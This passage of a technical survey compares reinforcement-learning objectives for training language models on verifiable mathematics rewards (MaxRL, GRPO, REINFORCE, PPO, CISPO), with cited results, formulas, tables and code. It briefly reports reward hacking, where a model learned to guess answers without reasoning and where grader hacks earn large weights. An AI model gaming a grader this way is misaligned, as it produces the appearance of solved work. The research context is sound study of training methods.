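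In the largest experiment, Tajwar and colleagues trained Qwen3 base models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on about 50,000 mathematics problems, for 1,000 steps with 16 samples per prompt. They report that MaxRL matched or beat GRPO on single attempts across the four main benchmarks. It needed 2.3 to 19.2 times fewer samples to reach the same pass@k, provided a perfect checker picks out the correct answer. GRPO's pass@k fell below the base model's at large k, while MaxRL improved on the base model in seven of eight comparisons. Tajwar and colleagues suggest that GRPO's extra emphasis on nearly solved prompts may contribute to its decline.

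With 4,096 attempts at each of the 30 AIME 2025 problems, the 4-billion-parameter base model and its GRPO version each solved 23 at least once, and the MaxRL version solved 27. The evidence that MaxRL taught the model to solve new problems is weaker than these totals suggest. The MaxRL version was the only one to solve three of the problems, but it gave just 15 correct answers in about 12,300 attempts at them. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so uniform guessing would produce about 12 correct answers. The other two models got none right in as many attempts, which is some evidence against pure luck, but checking the reasoning in those 15 answers would be more informative than the count.

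All these runs took one update per batch of fresh samples, with no clipping and no KL penalty, so they don't show how MaxRL's larger weights behave when a run reuses old samples.

### Whether one scaling is best

Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of these functions to the plain pass rate. With a single prompt, maximising any increasing function of p is the same as maximising p. With many prompts, a model flexible enough to pass all of them maximises every such function by doing so. They compare the choice to choosing between logistic and hinge loss in classification, where the better loss varies by task. They also question the likelihood argument. A prompt usually has many acceptable answers, and the logarithm of their total probability is an ordinary maximum-likelihood objective only when there is exactly one acceptable answer.

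The functions can rank updates differently when the model can't improve on every prompt at once. Suppose one update would raise a hard prompt's pass rate from 0.01 to 0.02, and another would raise an easier prompt's from 0.5 to 0.6. The easier prompt gains more in pass rate (0.10 against 0.01) and on GRPO's scale, 2 arcsin √p (0.20 against 0.08). On the logarithmic scale, the hard prompt gains more (0.69 against 0.18). The average pass rate is a natural measure of success if users will see one answer per question. There is a stronger case for the logarithm when a checker will choose among many samples, as in formal proof or code with thorough tests.

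The experiments complicate this advice, because MaxRL also had the best results on single attempts, which REINFORCE targets directly, and beat PKPO at pass@16, PKPO's own target. The objective affects the path of training as well as its endpoint, and a 1,000-step run stops well before that endpoint. MaxRL's results are a good reason to try the logarithm when many prompts have low pass rates, but they don't contradict Davis and Recht's view that the best scaling depends on the task. The grader's errors matter too, since a hack that passes the grader on a hard prompt gets the same large weight as a real solution. A later section includes the calculation.

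*CurveRL* (2026) sets each prompt's weight from the distribution of pass rates across prompts, rather than from a fixed function of p. Its gradient stays the same if all the pass rates rise or fall without changing order. This would help with a grader that is uniformly too lenient, but not with one that is lenient on only some prompts.

### Prompts on which no sample passes

When every sample fails, none of these weightings gives a signal towards a correct answer, because every completion in the group has a weight of zero. The exact logarithm would give such a prompt enormous emphasis, but the run can only apply it after a sample passes. At a pass rate of one in a million, about one in 60,000 groups of 16 samples contains a pass.

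Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2024) proved a related result in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*. The length of the expected gradient of the average reward is at most a constant times the reward's standard deviation to the power 2/3, so the gradient is close to zero when a prompt's samples all earn nearly the same reward, even a very poor one. In experiments with the already old language models GPT-2 and T5, three of seven datasets had many such prompts. The most promising remedy they found was a short phase of supervised training before reinforcement learning. On some datasets, reinforcement learning after supervised training on 1 per cent of the prompts reached 96 per cent of the reward it reached after supervised training on all of them.

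In *Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning*, Wen, He and colleagues (2026) keep training on an expert's solution to every problem, but multiply its loss by 1 minus the model's current pass rate on that problem, which they estimate from two samples. The weight falls from 1 on problems the model always fails to 0 on problems it always solves. On the MATH-500 benchmark, Qwen3-1.7B-Base scored 56.4 per cent before training, 52.2 after standard fine-tuning, 57.4 with the weighted loss and 59.4 with GRPO, which used eight samples per problem. With the weighted loss, the model can learn from problems on which all its samples fail, but only if someone can supply the solutions.

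## Deciding what to do with failed samples

Most runs produce many completions that fail the grader. Filtered fine-tuning discards them, while REINFORCE with a baseline gives them a negative weight. A third option keeps the negative weights but drops every prompt on which all samples fail or all samples pass.

### Passes and failures have the same average gradient

Suppose a pass earns +1 and a failure −1, with no baseline. For a prompt with pass rate p, the average gradient has two parts:

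- passes: Σ π(y | x) ∇log π(y | x) = ∇p
- failures: −Σ π(y | x) ∇log π(y | x) = −∇(1 − p) = ∇p

Training on passes alone therefore follows the same average gradient as training on failures alone, as long as the samples are fresh. Any difference that experiments find between them must come from the small number of samples, the step size, the way the software averages the loss, or the reuse of old samples.

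### Why a negative weight on old samples is unstable

The loss on a completion with a weight of −1 has no lower bound, so training repeatedly on the same failures in a stored dataset can lower it indefinitely.

The three-completion example shows this. A and B pass, C fails, and the stored samples have the original proportions of 0.18, 0.02 and 0.80. The table gives the probabilities of A, B and C, with the same step size per sample in each column. The last column uses a remedy explained below.

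| Steps | Failures discarded | Failures weighted −1 | Failures tapered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49, 0.03, 0.48 | 0.80, 0.02, 0.17 | 0.80, 0.02, 0.17 |
| 10 | 0.89, 0.04, 0.07 | 1.00, 0.00, 0.00 | 0.97, 0.02, 0.01 |
| 100 | 0.90, 0.10, 0.01 | 1.00, 0.00, 0.00 | 0.90, 0.10, 0.00 |

In the middle column, the log-probability of C is about −72 after ten steps and −783 after 100, and it is still falling at the same rate. The probability of B also falls to almost zero, although B passes. Pushing C down raises the other logits in proportion to their current probabilities, so A's logit rises far more than B's.

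The example has a separate logit for each completion. In a language model, the same parameters produce failed answers and all other text, so endlessly lowering the probability of old failures damages the model's other outputs.

### Tapering the negative weights

*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* proposes a remedy that keeps the failures but lets their weight shrink:

1. Sample completions, grade them +1 or −1, and store the log-probability of each.
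2. At each update, divide the completion's current probability by its stored probability, and treat this ratio as a constant.
3. Give every pass a weight of 1, whatever its ratio.
4. Give every failure a weight of minus its ratio, or −1 if the ratio is above 1.

In code, with one summed log-probability per completion:

```python
ratio = (logp - logp_old).exp().detach()
weights = torch.where(reward > 0, torch.ones_like(ratio), -ratio.clamp(max=1))
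loss = -(weights * logp).mean()
```

If a failure's log-probability has fallen from −50 to −53, the ratio of its current probability to its stored one is 0.05, so the update that lowers it is 95 per cent weaker. The ratio also bounds the objective. Multiplying ∇log π by the ratio gives ∇π divided by the stored probability, so the update lowers the probability itself, which cannot go below zero. Passes don't get this weight because it would slow learning on a correct solution that the current model rarely produces. In the example, tapering ends at the same distribution as discarding failures, but it removes C sooner.

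The tests of tapering used Llama 3 8B, with 16 stored solutions for each GSM8K training problem. Plain REINFORCE improved at first and then collapsed. By the end, most of its outputs lacked the phrase "The answer is", which the grader needed. PPO stopped improving early. Training only on passing solutions was stable but reached a substantially lower accuracy than tapering. On the harder MATH problems, tapering almost doubled the untrained model's accuracy.

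Uncapped importance ratios did as well as the tapered version in the default set-up, where about a third of the samples were failures. When 60 per cent were failures and the limit on gradient size was much looser, the uncapped ratios made the model worse, while the tapered version still improved it.

The baseline has a different role when samples are old. If a fraction p of the dataset passes and the baseline is c, passes carry this share of the total weight:

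p(1 − c) / (p(1 − c) + (1 − p)(1 + c))

If a pass earns a reward of 1 and a failure earns −1, a baseline of −1 gives failed samples zero weight, which is the same as discarding them. Passing samples then have 100 per cent of the total absolute weight. Accuracy was highest on both benchmarks when their share was 10 to 20 per cent. If half the samples pass, a baseline of 0.8 gives a share of 10 per cent, and that baseline is well above the mean reward of zero.

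AsymRE, a 2025 method from Meta, moves the baseline the other way, setting it slightly below the group's mean to favour passes. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) and *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) both show that on old samples this amounts to adding a supervised term that imitates the model that generated them. The two recommendations probably differ because AsymRE does not taper its negative weights, so they have to stay small. In an off-policy comparison in *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026), AsymRE averaged 48.4 per cent on seven mathematics benchmarks and GRPO 46.4, though GRPO scored higher on AMC 2023, AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) writes AsymRE's shift with the opposite sign, which would strengthen the push against failures, so the sign is worth checking before copying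 a formula.

### Comparing the treatments in one set-up

*A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) compared these treatments on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and LLaMA-3.2-3B-Instruct. Each iteration took 1,024 of about 860,000 mathematics problems and sampled four completions for each, with rewards of +1 or −1. The table gives average accuracy, in per cent, on Math500, Minerva Math and Olympiad Bench, with 16 answers per problem.

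| Method | What happens to failures | Qwen | LLaMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | – | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| RAFT | Discarded | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| RAFT++ | Discarded | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| REINFORCE | Weight of −1 | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| PPO | Advantage from a value network | 52.5 | 26.9 |
| GRPO | Negative weight, or zero if all four fail | 56.3 | 28.4 |
| Reinforce-Rej | Weight of −1, but only on prompts with mixed results | 56.4 | 28.5 |

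RAFT++ is RAFT with importance ratios and clipping, which the next section covers. The top three methods on Qwen are within 0.3 points of each other, too close to rank without error bars. The gap between REINFORCE and RAFT++ is more informative, since both use ratios and clipping and differ mainly in the weight given to failures, which is −1 in REINFORCE and 0 in RAFT++. REINFORCE scored 2.2 points lower than RAFT++ on Qwen and 3.4 points lower on LLaMA.

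Xiong and colleagues added GRPO's parts to REINFORCE one at a time to find out why GRPO performed better. They used the LLaMA model and measured reward on the training problems. Dropping prompts on which all four samples failed gave the largest gain. Dropping prompts on which all four passed did little by itself, and dropping both kinds gave a slightly better reward and steadier entropy. Also dividing by the standard deviation added almost nothing. They conclude that GRPO does better mostly because it ignores prompts with no correct sample.

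One of their results doesn't fit this explanation. Subtracting the group's mean reward also gives those prompts a weight of zero, yet the variant that only subtracted the mean did not improve the reward and moved the model further from its starting point. The ablation is good evidence that groups of four failures, each weighted −1, hurt REINFORCE on this model, but it is weaker evidence about what makes GRPO work.

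The harm probably comes from noise. By the identity above, fresh failures push towards a higher pass rate on average. But at a pass rate of 1 per cent, this average push is small, while the gradient from each failure is large. With rewards of ±1 at this pass rate, subtracting the exact mean reward lowers the average squared weight from 1 to about 0.04.

Dropping a prompt also wastes the compute spent on sampling it. *MCPO* (2026) describes RL-ZVP, a method that still trains on such groups, using token entropy to set the weights. *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) suggests drawing more samples for prompts with pass rates near zero, but only on theoretical grounds. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) cites earlier evidence that near misses give a much stronger training signal than random wrong answers.

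### Why training on passes alone learns quickly and then stalls

In Xiong and colleagues' runs, RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO for about 100 iterations, then slowed and fell behind. Its next-token entropy had dropped much faster than GRPO's on both models. A model with low entropy keeps sampling similar solutions, so it rarely finds new ones to learn from. When they raised the upper clipping limit on LLaMA, entropy stayed higher and RAFT++ did better late in training.

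A small calculation shows how passing samples can cause both the fast start and the stall. Suppose a model assigns equal probability to 200 completions, half of which pass. One update raises the logit of one passing completion by 3, and another lowers the logit of one failing completion by 3.

| Update | Pass rate | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.500 | 5.30 |
| One pass raised | 0.544 | 5.11 |
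| One failure lowered | 0.502 | 5.29 |

The raised completion's probability has gone from 0.5 to 9 per cent. The run will sample it more often and raise it again, taking probability from the other 99 correct answers. The lowered completion is rarely sampled again, and its probability spreads over everything else. For very small steps the two updates would raise the pass rate equally, as the identity requires, but repeated large steps on passes concentrate the model on whichever answers it sampled first. Training on both passes and failures slows this, because text that appears in both gets pushed up and down.

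Penalizing failed samples does not always preserve variety, however. In *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) changed the weights of individual tokens. They found that penalizing rare tokens in failed answers more heavily lowered entropy, while doing the same to common tokens raised it. Increasing the weights of tokens in passing answers, which are rewarded, had the opposite effects.

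### Training on failures alone

In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 problems from MATH, with eight samples per problem. One run updated the model only on passes and another only on failures. A third, Weighted-REINFORCE, used both, with a weight of 0.1 for passes and −1 for failures. The table shows the percentage of test problems solved within one attempt and within 256.

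| Training | MATH, 1 | MATH, 256 | AIME 2025, 1 | AIME 2025, 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Passes only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Failures only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| Weighted-REINFORCE | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 |

The model trained only on failures never received an update that directly raised the probability of a correct answer, yet its single-attempt accuracy on MATH was within a point of the best. Its accuracy at 256 attempts matched the untrained model's, while training only on passes lowered that accuracy by 5.7 points. The AIME figures at 256 attempts are less reliable because one problem is worth 3.3 points. Entropy stayed close to the untrained model's when training used only failures, but fell quickly when it used only passes.

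Zhu and colleagues explain that lowering a wrong token's logit raises the alternatives in proportion to the probabilities the model already gives them. The method therefore relies on the model already ranking good alternatives highly. Results from their second model, Qwen3-4B with its thinking mode switched off, fit this account. With thinking on, the model already had a single-attempt accuracy of 94.5 per cent on MATH. Training on failures brought its accuracy with thinking off to 94.0 per cent, while training on passes did not improve accuracy.

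They also note that all their models came from the Qwen family and that performance fell noticeably after hundreds of training steps on failures alone. Weighted-REINFORCE did not show this decline.

Tang and colleagues repeated the comparison on three models and got worse results from one-sided training:

- On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, passes alone and failures alone each helped, but less than using both. With failures alone, accuracy at 32 attempts only matched that of DAPO, a variant of GRPO trained on both.
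- On a Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, training on either kind alone damaged the model's reasoning.
- On Qwen3-8B-Base, failures alone gave no steady progress and eventually produced garbled characters. With passes alone, the model learned to guess answers without working through the problem, which Tang and colleagues class as reward hacking.

Weighted-REINFORCE did better, beating DAPO on average across five benchmarks for all three models, by between 0.8 and 1.2 points. When Tang and colleagues varied the balance on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, they got the best validation results by giving passes half the weight of failures. There is therefore more evidence for giving failures moderately more weight than for training on them alone.

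### Where the findings conflict

Zhu and colleagues' run on failures included prompts on which every sample failed, which Xiong and colleagues found harmful. Reward coding cannot explain the difference, because both teams used +1 and −1. Coding does matter within Xiong and colleagues' comparison, because with rewards of 1 and 0 and no baseline, failures get zero weight and REINFORCE becomes essentially RAFT++. Once a run subtracts the group's mean, the weights under the two codings differ only by a factor of two, which GRPO removes when it divides by the standard deviation. None of these studies varied the coding by itself, so this conclusion rests on the algebra.

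Model family is not a good explanation either, because training on failures alone worked on some Qwen models and ruined others, while tapered failures helped a Llama model. The share of prompts on which every attempt fails seems more likely to matter. Before training, Zhu and colleagues' Qwen model solved 88 per cent of MATH test problems within eight attempts, so few groups would have contained only failures. Xiong and colleagues' LLaMA model started at 26 per cent on Math500. At that accuracy, at least 30 per cent of groups of four would contain no pass, and more if some problems are much harder than others.

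The age of the samples may also contribute, because negative weights become riskier as the model moves away from the one that generated the samples. Judging by the batch sizes, Zhu and colleagues made four updates per batch of samples, while Tang and colleagues made 16. But clipping limits the effect, and the training problems also differed, so settling this would require an experiment that varied only the number of updates.

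### Signs to watch during a run

Logging entropy from the first step takes little compute. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's account, describes a search agent whose entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps as it stopped exploring. But low entropy does not prove that training is going wrong. Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, compared six training objectives at two model sizes and found that entropy did not consistently predict which objective would produce more accurate reasoning. Failed answers generally had higher entropy than correct ones, so average entropy can fall because more answers pass. Logging entropy separately for passes and failures removes this effect.

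Under a group baseline, only prompts with mixed results, where some samples pass and others fail, provide a learning signal. For a prompt with pass rate p and K samples, the chance of a mixed group is 1 − pᴷ − (1 − p)ᴷ. At a pass rate of 0.05, it is 19 per cent with four samples and 56 per cent with 16. If the share of mixed groups falls, it helps to check whether prompts are moving to all-pass, which calls for harder prompts, or to all-fail, which calls for more samples or easier prompts.

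Accuracy over many attempts can reveal a loss of variety that single-attempt accuracy does not show. If c of n samples pass, an unbiased estimate of the chance that at least one of k attempts passes is 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With two passes in 16 samples, the estimate for four attempts is 45 per cent. Engineers should measure this on held-out problems and compare it with the starting model's result. On MATH, training on passes alone raised single-attempt accuracy by 11 points, but accuracy over 256 attempts fell below the starting model's.

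## Deciding whether PPO's extra parts are needed

PPO adds five things to REINFORCE: an importance ratio, a clipping rule, several updates on each batch of samples, a value network and a KL penalty. Each addresses a different problem, and an engineer can often remove one and keep the others. GRPO, for example, has no value network but keeps the ratio and the clipping.

### The importance ratio

Sampling is slow, so an engineer may want more than one update from each batch. After the first update, the stored samples come from a slightly older model. The importance ratio ρ corrects for this by comparing the current model with the one that did the sampling:

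J = Σ π(y | x) r(y) = Σ π_old(y | x) ρ(y) r(y), where ρ(y) = π(y | x) / π_old(y | x)

Since ∇ρ = ρ ∇log π, each stored completion's gradient now has a weight of ρ times its reward. In the three-completion example, the first update moved the probabilities of A, B and C from 0.18, 0.02 and 0.80 to 0.49, 0.03 and 0.48, so their ratios ρ are about 2.7, 1.4 and 0.6. The stored data contain A and B in the proportions 90 to 10. Multiplying by ρ changes these to 94 to 6, as in a fresh sample.

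At the first update on fresh samples, π equals π_old, so every ratio is 1. The weight is then the reward minus the baseline, and the update is REINFORCE with a baseline. The ratio is therefore unnecessary in a run that takes one update per batch, provided the sampling and training software compute the same probabilities.

PPO calculates a ratio for each token instead of one for the whole completion. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a token-level ratio corrects the choice of the next token but not the probability of reaching the text before it. The correction is therefore biased, but much less noisy than one that uses the whole completion's ratio. If each token's log-ratio varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.02, the log-ratio of a 1,000-token completion has a standard deviation of 0.63, so a change of one standard deviation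 multiplies or divides the completion's ratio by about 1.9.

### The clipping rule

Clipping limits how much one batch can change the model. For each token, PPO takes the smaller of two terms, where A is the token's weight and ε is often 0.2:

min(ρ A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A)

The clip function replaces ratios below 0.8 with 0.8 and ratios above 1.2 with 1.2. If the smaller term contains one of these constants, its gradient is zero.

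| Ratio | Weight | ρ A | Clipped term | Smaller term | Multiplier on ∇log π |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | +1 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 1.3 | +1 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0 (vanishes) |
| 0.7 | −1 | −0.7 | −0.8 | −0.8 | 0 (vanishes) |
| 1.3 | −1 | −1.3 | −1.2 | −1.3 | −1.3 |

The gradient vanishes when a token has already moved more than 20 per cent in the direction its weight pushes. If it has moved the wrong way, the gradient stays, so the model can still correct it. This function computes the last column:

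```python
import torch

def ppo_multiplier(ratio, weight, eps=0.2):
    logp = torch.tensor(ratio).double().log().requires_grad_()
    rho = logp.exp()                  # old log-probability set to zero
    clipped = rho.clamp(1 - eps, 1 + eps)
    objective = torch.minimum(rho * weight, clipped * weight)
    return torch.autograd.grad(objective, logp)[0].item()

assert ppo_multiplier(1.0, 0.75) == 0.75      # first update: REINFORCE
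assert ppo_multiplier(1.3, 1.0) == 0
assert ppo_multiplier(0.7, -1.0) == 0
```

If we treat each completion in the three-completion example as a single token, the first update moves all three past their limits. With the mean reward as the baseline, A and B have positive weights and ratios above 1.2, while C has a negative weight and a ratio below 0.8, so a second update on the same batch would change nothing. The first update was very large, however, and in most runs only a small share of tokens reach the limit.

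Clipping does not guarantee that the ratio stays between 0.8 and 1.2. A single large update can jump past the limit, and updates on other tokens can push a clipped token's ratio further because all tokens share the same parameters. The multiplier in the last row of the table also has no limit. A token with a weight of −1 and a ratio of 10 gets a multiplier of −10, so some implementations use dual clipping, which adds a second threshold and removes the gradient when the ratio exceeds it.

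### Several updates per batch

Engineers get several updates from a batch by splitting it into smaller pieces, going through it more than once, or both. Even in a single pass, the later pieces are slightly off-policy because updates on the earlier ones have already changed the model. More updates per batch reduce the sampling needed but make the samples staler. Taking several updates per batch creates most of the need for ratios and clipping, since neither has any effect when the model and the sampler are identical.

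### The value network

A value network is a second trained model, often as large as the policy, that predicts the final reward from an unfinished completion. PPO uses these predictions in a formula called generalized advantage estimation to give each token its own weight.

Let V_t be the prediction just before token t. Each token first gets the change in prediction that follows it, δ_t = V_{t+1} − V_t, and the last token gets the actual reward minus the last prediction. The token's weight then adds up its own change and the later ones, which a setting λ between 0 and 1 discounts:

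A_t = δ_t + λ δ_{t+1} + λ² δ_{t+2} + …

Suppose the network predicts rewards of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.2 before the three tokens of a completion that earns a reward of 1. The changes from each prediction to the next, and from the last prediction to the actual reward, are 0.1, −0.4 and 0.8.

| λ | First token | Second token | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | −0.40 | 0.80 |
| 0.95 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.80 |
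| 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.80 |

With λ at 0, the second token gets a negative weight because the prediction fell after it. If the predictions are accurate, this assigns credit usefully, since the second token was a mistake and the third recovered from it. But if the prediction of 0.2 is wrong, the update makes a good token less likely. Using predictions in place of the actual reward is called bootstrapping, and it reduces variance but adds bias.

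When λ is 1, the intermediate predictions cancel, and each token's weight is the final reward minus the prediction before that token. The value network is then only a baseline, so its errors add noise but no bias. If it also predicts the same number at every position, a leave-one-out or other prompt-level baseline could do the same job with less compute.

### The KL penalty

PPO runs on language models usually subtract β log(π / π_ref) from each token's reward, where π is the model being trained and π_ref is the starting model. The penalty is zero at the start of training because the two models are identical. It is most useful with a learned reward model, which may give high scores to text unlike anything in its training data. Ahmadian and colleagues describe the penalty as crucial in that setting because the model becomes less coherent without it. However, it requires keeping the starting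 model in memory and limits changes that would improve the model being trained.

GRPO puts the KL penalty in the loss instead. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows that GRPO's version lacks an importance ratio, so its gradient generally differs from the gradient of the intended penalty. This matters even at the first update, because the missing ratio equals 1 there but its gradient is not zero.

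Working out both gradients at the first update gives GRPO's penalty a weight of β(π_ref/π − 1) on each token, as in the earlier section, while the corrected version gives −β log(π/π_ref). With β at 0.1:

| Probability under the reference | Current probability | GRPO's weight | Corrected weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.50 | −0.05 | −0.07 |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | +0.10 | +0.07 |
| 0.50 | 0.005 | +9.90 | +0.46 |

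The two versions are similar when the model has changed only a little. In the last row, GRPO's weight is more than 20 times too large. The model rarely samples such a token, but when it does, the penalty can outweigh the reward.

### The 2024 case against PPO

Ahmadian and colleagues made the best-known argument that language models do not need most of PPO's extra parts. They trained Pythia-6.9B and Llama-7B, both now very old, to summarise Reddit posts (the TL;DR dataset) and to hold helpful and harmless conversations. The rewards came from a reward model trained on human preferences.

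*Back to Basics* tested PPO with its parts removed one at a time. Clipping affected fewer than 5 per cent of terms per batch on average, and turning it off made no meaningful difference. Removing the ratio as well slightly improved the reward, if anything. In the variance test described earlier, which varied PPO's λ, the reward was highest at λ = 1, which means no bootstrapping.

GPT-4 then compared each model's answers with reference answers. The table shows how often it preferred the model's answer, in per cent:

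| Method | TL;DR, Pythia | Dialogue, Pythia | Dialogue, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, four samples per prompt | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |
| RAFT, four samples per prompt | 73.2 | 42.1 | 63.3 |
| REINFORCE with a running-average baseline | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| Policy gradient with a learned baseline | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |

The learned-baseline method is PPO without the ratio, clipping or bootstrapping, so comparing it with PPO isolates the effect of those parts better than comparing RLOO with PPO does. It beat PPO by 2.8 points on summaries and by 20.3 points on dialogue with Llama.

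RAFT came close to RLOO in some of these tests, but it was more sensitive to errors in the reward. When Ahmadian and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 3 or 5 to the reward, RAFT's training reward fell much further than RLOO's, because noise can make RAFT keep the wrong completion. If the true rewards of two completions differ by 1 and the noise on each has a standard deviation of 3, RAFT keeps the worse one 41 per cent of the time. RLOO's weights also become much noisier, but on average they are still +1 for the better completion and −1 for the worse.

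### Was PPO tuned well enough?

The 20-point gap in the Llama result may partly reflect a badly tuned PPO run. PPO's answers averaged 16.5 tokens, compared with 60.6 for RLOO and 39.1 for the learned-baseline method. Asked why stretching too hard hurts, the PPO model produced a single short sentence. A judge looking for the more helpful answer would probably mark such replies down.

Ahmadian and colleagues tried two learning rates for PPO and three for RLOO and RAFT. This difference probably did not matter, because the extra rate was the highest and every method ended up using the lowest. But PPO's value network has its own settings, which are not tuned by trying different learning rates for the policy. The summarisation result is a better guide to PPO's disadvantage, and the gap there was small.

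Later comparisons on mathematics also provide little evidence that the value network helps. As described earlier, PPO scored below GRPO on both models in the tests by Xiong and colleagues, who report tuning every method. The two methods scored about the same on MATH in the study of training on failures alone. These results suggest starting without a value network, although one could still be useful, particularly for long tasks in which some steps matter far more than others.

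### When the ratio needs clipping

Xiong and colleagues contradict the 2024 finding on clipping. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B using RAFT with importance ratios but no clipping, the training reward fell below that of plain RAFT. Adding clipping gives RAFT++, which did better than plain RAFT. They suggest that clipping matters because the few tokens it affects are those whose ratios are furthest from 1.

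The ratio can make large changes larger. Plain RAFT gives an accepted token a weight of 1 however much its probability has risen. With an unclipped ratio, a token whose probability has tripled gets a weight of 3, so its probability rises even faster. Clipping stops this once the ratio passes 1.2.

Answer length is a more likely cause of the two teams' disagreement than the number of updates. Ahmadian and colleagues made two updates per batch, and the batch sizes that Xiong and colleagues used also imply two, if they made one pass through the data. In the Llama dialogue runs, answers from PPO and the learned-baseline method averaged fewer than 40 tokens, while the mathematics runs allowed up to 4,096, which leaves room for many more extreme ratios. The evidence against unclipped ratios is a training curve from one model. It is a reason to keep clipping as a safeguard that takes little compute,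 but it doesn't prove that every run needs clipping.

### Samples that start off-policy

Another reason to use ratios in large runs is that the samples can be slightly off-policy even before the first update. These runs now usually sample with one program, such as vLLM or SGLang, and calculate gradients with another, such as FSDP or Megatron. The two can give the same token different probabilities even with identical parameters. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists differences in numerical routines and precision, and the effects of batching, among the causes.

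*Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch* separates the total ratio into two factors. Suppose the sampling program gave a token a probability of 0.50, while the training program gives it 0.40 before an update and 0.44 after. The update ratio is 0.44/0.40, or 1.1, and the mismatch ratio is 0.40/0.50, or 0.8. Their product, 0.88, is the total ratio, which is the current model's probability divided by the sampling program's (0.44/0.50).

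*Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) points out that PPO's clipping limits the effect of the ratio between new and old token probabilities, but cannot fix a mismatch between the probabilities computed by the sampler and the training program. If the training program recalculates the old probabilities, the ratio is exactly 1 at the first update and doesn't reveal the mismatch. If the run uses the sampler's probabilities instead, clipping may remove the gradient from a token whose probability training has not yet changed.

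A common remedy is truncated importance sampling, which multiplies each token's gradient by the mismatch ratio but caps that ratio, typically at 2. With that cap, a ratio of 5 becomes 2. Capping limits the noise but adds some bias. A stricter variant, masked importance sampling, drops any token whose ratio exceeds the cap.

Other remedies reduce the mismatch itself. *FP8-RL* (2026) describes several, including matching the numerical routines in the two programs and using the 16-bit format FP16 in both. In a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its subnetworks, the sampler can record which subnetworks it used so that the training program uses them too.

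Asynchronous training makes the samples older still. In an ordinary run, some processors sit idle while others finish sampling or training. An asynchronous run samples and trains at the same time, so the trainer may be several updates ahead of the model that produced its current batch. One such design, PipelineRL, sends new parameters to the sampler in the middle of a completion, so the beginning and end of one answer can come from different versions of the model.

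### Truncated ratios in place of PPO's clipping

In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) tested these choices with more than 400,000 GPU-hours of experiments. Most experiments trained an 8-billion-parameter model on automatically checked mathematics problems. To compare methods, they fitted a curve to each run's pass rate on held-out problems and estimated the level at which the pass rate would flatten.

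One study compared DAPO, which uses PPO-style clipping, with GSPO, which uses one importance ratio per completion, and with CISPO. CISPO multiplies REINFORCE's log-probability gradient by an importance ratio that is capped and treated as a constant.

CISPO and PPO differ most for tokens that have already moved a long way. This table gives the multiplier on ∇log π, with PPO's limit at 0.2 and an illustrative cap of 2 for CISPO:

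| Ratio | Weight | PPO | CISPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | +1 | 0 | 1.3 |
| 3 | +1 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.7 | −1 | 0 | −0.7 |
| 3 | −1 | −3 | −2 |

PPO discards the gradient in the first three cases, while CISPO keeps it and limits its size. The difference matters most for rare tokens. With PPO's limit at 0.2, a useful token that starts at a probability of 0.01 stops receiving upward updates from a batch once its probability reaches 0.012.

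In the initial comparison, both CISPO and GSPO reached a substantially higher estimated final pass rate than DAPO. Khatri and colleagues chose CISPO, which was slightly better than GSPO late in training. They combined it with other choices into a recipe called ScaleRL, then reversed one choice at a time in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours each. Going back to DAPO's loss in this recipe gave a similar final pass rate but made learning less efficient, with a fitted exponent of 1.77 instead of 2.01. A higher exponent means that a run gets closer to its ceiling with a given increase in compute. CISPO was also less sensitive to the exact clipping threshold.

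The effect of numerical precision also depended on the recipe. In the initial set-up, computing the model's final layer in 32-bit precision in both programs raised the estimated final pass rate from 0.52 to 0.61, far more than the 0.02 margin of error measured across repeated runs of the final recipe, ScaleRL. In ScaleRL, the same change made little difference on the 8-billion-parameter model but helped on a larger mixture-of-experts model. A fix that looks essential in one recipe can therefore look redundant in another that already limits the same problem.

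They got the best results from asynchronous training by letting the trainer run up to eight updates ahead. PipelineRL reached about the same final pass rate as a more conventional set-up but needed less compute, mostly because processors spent less time idle.

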